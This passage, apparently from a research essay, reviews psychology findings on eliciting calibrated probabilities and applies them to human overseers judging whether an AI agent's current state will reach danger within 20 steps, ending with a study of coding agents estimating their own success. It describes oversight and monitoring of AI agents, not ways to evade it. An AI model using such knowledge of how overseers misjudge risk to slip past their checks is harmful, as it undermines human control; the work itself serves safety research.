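Many people would rather say "unlikely" than "8%", but nobody can compare "unlikely" with α without knowing what the speaker means by it. Intelligence agencies have tried to solve this problem with official lists of terms. Dhami (2018) found that analysts still use a wide variety of phrases, and may not use some of them in the recommended way.

*Insights into Flood Risk Misperceptions of Homeowners in the Dutch River Delta* cites research on flu vaccination in which verbal answers may have predicted people's behaviour better than percentages did. The flood researchers therefore asked homeowners to rate their risk in one of seven verbal categories, but they also wanted a more precise estimate, because the same phrase can mean different things to different people. That ambiguity is a serious drawback here, because the aim is to find out whether the agent's chance of danger reaches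 10%, not to predict what an overseer would do.

A vivid story may also influence verbal answers more than numerical ones. In Betsch, Haase and colleagues' *The narrative bias revisited* (2015), stories about single cases affected people's risk judgements even when they also had statistics, and the effect was strongest on a measure without numbers. An overseer who has just read about a spectacular failure might move from "unlikely" to "likely" more readily than from 5% to 50%.

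If an organisation insists on words, it should print the numbers beside them:

> Is danger within 20 steps very unlikely (below 2%), unlikely (2% up to 10%), possible (10% up to 50%) or likely (50% or more)?

One boundary between phrases has to be at α. An organization can choose the others by asking its staff what probability each phrase suggests, then placing each boundary where the answers for the two neighboring phrases overlap least.

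### Judging a range and producing one

An answer of 10% can mean that the overseer is confident that one run in ten will fail. It can also mean that she has no idea whether the agent nearly always fails from this state or nearly never does. Engineers who want to know which could ask her for a range:

> Engineers will rerun the agent 1,000 times from this state. What is the smallest range that you are 90% sure will contain the number of runs that reach danger?

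When people estimate a quantity by giving a range, the range is usually far too narrow. *Naïve Sampling and Format Dependence in Subjective Probability Calibration* (Hansson, Juslin and Winman, 2003) reviews studies in which ranges that people were 100% sure of often contained only about 40% of the true values.

Hansson and colleagues tested whether people judge probabilities better when someone else has chosen the range. Twenty students gave ranges for the populations of various countries, at confidence levels of 50%, 75% and 100%. Another twenty saw those ranges and judged the probability that each contained the true figure. The second group was overconfident by about 10 percentage points, significantly less than the first. When the second group then gave their own ranges, they became as overconfident as the first group.

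This happens because people remember a few similar cases and treat them as if they were the whole population. Someone who remembers three Asian countries might give the smallest and largest of their populations as her range. A fourth country is equally likely to rank first, second, third or last among the four, so half the time it will fall outside her range. Judging how likely a fixed range is to contain the value avoids this problem, because the share of remembered cases inside the range is a rough estimate but about right on average.

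Winman, Hansson and Juslin (2004), in *Subjective Probability Intervals*, confirmed the result in two further experiments, in which judging the ranges "almost abolished" the overconfidence. They also used the result to design a method in which a computer shows a person a range, asks how likely the range is to contain the answer, and widens or narrows it until the person reaches the required confidence. But the benefit did not last when people went back to producing ranges themselves.

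For the overseer, engineers can choose a range that starts at the threshold:

> If engineers reran the agent 1,000 times from this state, how likely is it that at least 100 of the runs would reach danger?

The plain question about the chance of danger already gives the overseer an event and asks for its probability. Hansson and colleagues note that people often answer such questions fairly realistically, so there is no reason to expect the same large improvement from rewording this one.

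If engineers need a range from an overseer, they should ask for its two ends separately. Matthew Mandelkern and a co-author describe a study in which people's 80% ranges contained the true value 39% of the time when they gave a single range, and 57% of the time when they estimated each end separately.

### Probabilities for a full set of ranges

Another method divides all the possible answers into ranges and asks for a probability for each, with a total of 100%. Haran, Moore and Morewedge (2010), in *A simple remedy for overprecision in judgment*, expected this to reduce overconfidence because it makes people consider extreme values they would otherwise overlook. They calculated a 90% range from each person's answers and compared it with the 90% ranges that people gave directly:

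| What people estimated | Participants | Correct, range given directly | Correct, range from the full set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature in Pittsburgh a month later | 103 | 74% | 88% |
| Temperature in Washington a month later | 116 | 29% | 74% |
| Years in which US presidents were first elected | 334 | 54% | 77% |

The ranges were better mainly because they were wider. Their midpoints were no closer to the truth. In the third experiment, people who used the full set first also gave wider ranges when asked directly, about 21 years compared with 16.

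Hu and Simmons (2023), in *Does Constructing a Belief Distribution Truly Reduce Overconfidence?*, suspected that some of this was an illusion. Someone who sees eight boxes may feel that she ought to put some probability in most of them, even if she thinks some of the outcomes are impossible. That would widen her range without making her less confident. So they had people make a prediction, had some of them fill in a full set of ranges, and then asked everyone how likely the prediction was to be nearly right.

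In ten experiments, filling in the ranges usually made people more confident, though it sometimes had no effect. In one, 583 American football fans predicted teams' scores. On average, they expected to be within five points 60% of the time, but they were within five points only 38% of the time. Those who had filled in the ranges gave estimates about 4 percentage points higher than the others. Another experiment, with 1,816 people, found a similar increase whether people made their prediction before or after filling in the ranges. Hu and Simmons think that assigning probabilities reinforces what people already believe. They had expected filling in the ranges to make people less confident, and in most of the experiments where they checked, the ranges did get wider, as Haran and colleagues had found.

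Unneeded entries in the boxes could easily change an overseer's label. If she is sure that fewer than 10% of reruns would fail, she should put 100% in the lowest of ten equal boxes. Suppose she instead puts 2% in each of the other nine just to avoid leaving them empty. Using the middle of each box, her answers then imply an average failure rate of 14%, which changes the state's label to dangerous.

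The choice of boxes matters too. An overseer with no idea who spread her answers evenly over ten equal boxes would give a 90% chance that the failure rate is above 10%. With the boxes in this question, she would give 40%:

> If engineers reran the agent many times from this state, what share of runs would reach danger? Divide 100% among these answers: below 1%, 1–5%, 5–10%, 10–30%, above 30%.

The method does show how an overseer spreads her probability across possible failure rates, which a single number hides. Her five answers might be 30%, 30%, 15%, 15% and 10%. She then thinks there is a 75% chance that the failure rate is below the threshold, but the average rate implied by her answers is 11.7%, because the rate would be very high if she were wrong. A state that gets answers like these is a good candidate for reruns. But Haran and colleagues did not test the method on events that either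 happen or don't, and the later experiments give no reason to think it would make her less overconfident.

### Comparing states

In the causes-of-death study, people could usually tell which of two causes was more common, even though their estimates of the numbers were far off. An overseer might likewise be able to rank 50 states by danger.

A ranking contains no threshold, so all 50 states could be safe, or all 50 dangerous. Engineers have to find the place where the chance of danger passes 10%. If the ranking is correct, they can do this by rerunning the agent from the state in the middle, then from the middle of whichever half contains the threshold, and so on. Six states are enough. Alternatively, they can give her a state whose failure rate they already know:

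> Engineers reran the agent many times from state R, and 10% of the runs reached danger within 20 steps. Is the state in front of you more or less dangerous than state R?

Comparing a state with state R helps if more than half the variance in the overseer's errors is common to both states. The overseer whose errors have a standard deviation of 1 in log-odds mislabels a state with a 5% chance of danger 23% of the time when she judges it alone. If her errors about the two states are unrelated, comparing them raises this to 30%, because she has to judge two states instead of one. If 80% of the variance is shared, for example because she exaggerates every risk, most of the error cancels out and she is wrong only 12% of the time. State R should therefore be as similar as possible to the states she is judging.

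### Listing the ways to fail

Asking the overseer to think of each way the agent might reach danger may not improve the estimate, because research on listing the causes of an event has produced opposite results.

Support theory, which Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler published in 1994, holds that the judged probability of an event depends on how it is described, and that a more detailed description usually makes it seem more likely. *Memory and Probability* cites their finding that people gave a higher probability to death from "cancer, heart attack, or any other causes" than to death from "other causes", even though the longer phrase only spelled out what the shorter one included. Naming a cause makes it easier to remember examples. Fault-tree studies in the 1970s found a similar effect using a diagram of reasons a car might not start. When researchers removed some of the reasons, people raised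 the probability of "all other problems" by far too little.

Karmarkar and Kupor's Unlikelihood Effect is in the opposite direction. They told people that everyone had a 58% chance of getting a flea bite that causes an infection. People who also read how the 58% was divided among seven kinds of flea, with 8% from one, 10% from another and so on, thought infection was less likely than those who saw only the total. According to UC San Diego's *The More Specifics People Have on Potential Dangers*, extra details also made people think they were less likely to win something, so wishful thinking is not the reason.

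Ingendahl, Woitzel and Alves (2024), in *Who shows the Unlikelihood Effect*, repeated the flea experiment and asked 192 people to explain their answers. Most of those who saw the seven figures answered close to 58%. A minority gave very low answers, and some of them had averaged the seven figures, which gives about 8%, instead of adding them. People who mentioned the 58% in their explanation showed no unlikelihood effect.

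Help with the arithmetic reduced the effect, as it should if poor arithmetic is the cause. In three further experiments with about 400 people each, the difference between the groups was 0.70 standard deviations without help, 0.23 with a pie chart, and zero after people had practised on a similar sum. The same kinds of help were less effective with other stories. When 21 proteins accounted for a total risk of 96%, a pie chart reduced the effect only from 1.39 to 0.87 standard deviations, so misunderstanding may not be the whole explanation.

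The experiments differ in what people received and what they had to supply:

| | Support theory and fault trees | Unlikelihood Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Causes | Familiar, but easy to forget | Mostly unfamiliar names |
| Probability of each cause | People have to judge it | The researchers supply it, and it is usually small |
| What the list adds | Reasons why the event could happen | Small numbers that people have to add up |
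| Judged probability of the event | Rises | Falls |

Like numbers, added detail can lower the estimate. In six studies reported in *Unpacking Unpacking*, Redden and Frederick (2011) found that listing the details of an event often made it seem less likely, especially if people already had those details in mind. The longer description added nothing they didn't know but was harder to take in, and they seem to have treated that difficulty as a sign that the event was unlikely.

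An overseer of a new system is closer to the people in the fault-tree studies. She probably hasn't thought of every way it can fail, and nobody can give her the probabilities. The question for her might be:

> List the ways the agent could reach danger within 20 steps. For each one, what is the chance that it happens first? What is the chance that something not on your list happens first?

A computer can add up the overseer's estimates of the probability that each kind of failure happens first, because only one can happen first. An overseer who would have said 6% might now give 4%, 3% and 2% to three kinds of failure and 3% to anything else, which makes 12% and changes the label. That is an improvement only if 6% was too low. Long lists are also likely to give totals that are too high, because random errors raise the average estimate of a small risk. If her errors have a standard deviation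 of 1 in log-odds, her estimates for ten failures with a 1% chance each would add up to about 16% on average, compared with about 13% if she judged the whole 10% risk at once. Engineers should compare the totals with the results of reruns before relying on them.

If the probabilities come from recorded runs, the overseer is in the same position as the people who read about the fleas. Engineers should then show her only the total, or at least include it with the separate figures.

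### Help before the answer

When engineers give the overseer a figure from recorded runs, they can also ask how the state in front of her differs from the others:

> Of the last 500 states in which this agent was about to delete files, 2% led to danger within 20 steps. What makes this state more or less dangerous than those? What chance would you give that it leads to danger within 20 steps?

Deciding which states are similar is difficult. The same state might also belong to a group in which the disk was nearly full, and 12% of those might have led to danger. The state looks safe by one figure and dangerous by the other, so engineers should choose the groups before anyone has an opinion about the state. A base rate will not always outweigh a memorable failure, since the stories in Betsch and colleagues' research influenced people who had the statistics in front of them.

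A second kind of help is to ask for reasons why the answer might be wrong. Haran and colleagues describe an experiment by Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff, in which people chose between two answers to a question and said how sure they were. They were much too sure when they expressed high confidence, and less so if they had first considered evidence against their choice. An overseer who puts the chance of danger at 4% is 96% sure that the agent will be safe, so the same exercise would tend to raise her estimate. If she had said 90%, it would tend to lower it. This is useful if her estimates are too extreme, but harmful if they are already too cautious. It seems fairer to ask for reasons on both sides:

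> Give your estimate. Write down one reason it might be too low and one reason it might be too high. Then give a second estimate.

Engineers could average the two estimates. *Effect of confidence interval construction on judgment accuracy* mentions Herzog and Hertwig's suggestion that considering the opposite leads people to draw on different knowledge for their second estimate, which makes averaging more useful.

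A premortem goes further and asks people to imagine that the failure has already happened:

> It is 20 steps later, and the agent has done serious damage. What happened? Now return to the present and give the chance that it reaches danger within 20 steps.

A premortem may well bring up failures that the overseer had not considered. But she considers only causes of failure, so according to support theory, the exercise will probably raise her estimate whether or not it was too low. It is safer to use a premortem to list possible failures and to ask for the probabilities separately.

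Structured expert elicitation combines several of these steps in a fixed order. *How To Survey Confidence* quotes a study in which experts gave a realistic lower limit, an upper limit and a best guess, and then said how confident they were that the truth lay between the limits. Their 80% confidence ranges contained the truth 68.1% of the time. They were still overconfident, but much less so than experts in earlier studies.

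Test questions with known answers can improve the estimates further. In *The effects of feedback on judgmental interval predictions* (2004), people who forecast ranges for a series of figures were overconfident at first and improved significantly after feedback. Most of the improvement came from learning how much the series varied at random, rather than from simply switching to very wide ranges.

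Overseers could get unusually precise feedback of this kind. If engineers have already rerun the agent 1,000 times from a test state, they can tell an overseer who estimates a 10% chance of failure that the true figure is, for example, 23%, give or take about 3 points. After feedback on fifty such states, she would know whether she exaggerates small risks or underestimates large ones.

The psychologist Jonathan Baron, quoted in the blog post *An idea for getting approximately calibrated 50% subjective probability ranges* (2025), thinks that overconfidence in ranges is a psychological problem that no mathematical correction will fix consistently, though some psychological methods might help a lot. Engineers could try both approaches by giving an overseer feedback on half of the test states, then checking whether her remaining errors on the other half are regular enough to correct mathematically.

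### Asking AI agents to look for bugs

The closest evidence about AI systems comes from agents that estimated their own chances of success. Kaddour and colleagues gave coding agents 100 software tasks and had a second agent, built on the same model, estimate the probability that each finished solution was correct. In the standard version the second agent reviewed the solution, and in the other they told it to find problems with the solution first.

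The table shows the calibration error, which is the average gap between the stated probabilities and the actual success rates, and the AUROC, which is 0.5 for guessing:

| Model | Tasks solved | Calibration error, review | Calibration error, bug search | AUROC, review | AUROC, bug search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Codex | 35% | 0.42 | 0.30 | 0.58 | 0.55 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.57 |
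| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 0.37 | 0.24 | 0.55 | 0.64 |

Searching for bugs improved calibration for all three models. For example, one failed solution added a missing identifier to a library catalogue's search. The reviewer saw a small, sensible change and gave it an 85% chance of being correct. The agent that looked for bugs noticed that another part of the program would still leave the identifier out, and gave the solution a 25% chance.

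Not all of the improvement came from such discoveries. The GPT agent lowered its estimates by about the same amount for correct solutions (0.11) as for wrong ones (0.12), so it had become more pessimistic without getting any better at telling them apart. Kaddour and colleagues improved its calibration much more by adjusting the original estimates mathematically, which reduced the error to 0.01. But because the agent could barely tell correct solutions from wrong ones, the adjusted estimates can be well calibrated simply by staying close to the base rate of 35% for every task. The Gemini and Claude agents did lower their estimates more for wrong solutions, but with only 100 tasks, the difference could be due to chance.

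Estimates made partway through a task had even smaller calibration errors for two of the models, at 0.19 for GPT and 0.21 for Claude after three-quarters of the steps. The improvement again came mostly from pessimism. The agents' confidence fell as they worked, by about as much in successful runs as in failed ones.

Kaddour and colleagues did not test any of this on people. An overseer might search for problems more carefully than these agents did, or she might find something wrong with every state and label them all dangerous. The agents also judged finished work, where the bug was either there or not, while an overseer has to judge what may still happen. The equivalent question for her would be:

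> Look for anything that could lead this agent into danger in its next 20 steps, and write down what you find. Then give the chance that it reaches danger.

Engineers could easily test this by asking half of a group of overseers this version of the question and the other half the plain version, then comparing both sets of answers with how often the system fails in reruns.

Only the bug search has been tested on judgements of an AI system's chances, and there the judges were AI agents too:

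| Framing | What it may improve | Size of the effect | Tested on judgements of AI systems? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A number, with α applied afterwards | Agreement | Not measured; people's own thresholds ran from 0.5% to 60% | No |
| Naming both outcomes | Accuracy overall | More accurate; size not reported | No |
| A scale with the answers shown | Calibration | Removed the surplus of 50% answers | No |
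| A magnified scale | Calibration for very small risks | Median for sextuplets fell from 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000 | No |
| Words without numbers | None of the four; likely to reduce agreement | Not measured | No |
| Judging a given range | Calibration | Overconfidence of about 10 points, far less than for ranges people produced | No |
| A full set of ranges | Calibration of the ranges only | 15 to 45 points more ranges correct, but confidence in predictions often about 4 points higher | No |
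| Comparing states | Discrimination | Usually right when one risk was at least twice the other | No |
| Listing ways to fail | Uncertain | Raised estimates in some designs and lowered them in others | No |
| Adding up supplied probabilities | Coherence | Unlikelihood Effect fell from 0.70 standard deviations to between 0 and 0.23, less in other stories | No |
| Reasons against one's answer | Calibration | Lower confidence; size not reported | No |
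| Limits first, confidence afterwards | Calibration | 68% correct for 80% ranges | No |
| Feedback on test questions | Calibration | Significant improvement; size not reported | No |
| Looking for bugs first | Calibration, and perhaps discrimination | Calibration error fell by 0.12 to 0.13 | Yes, but with AI agents as the judges, not people |
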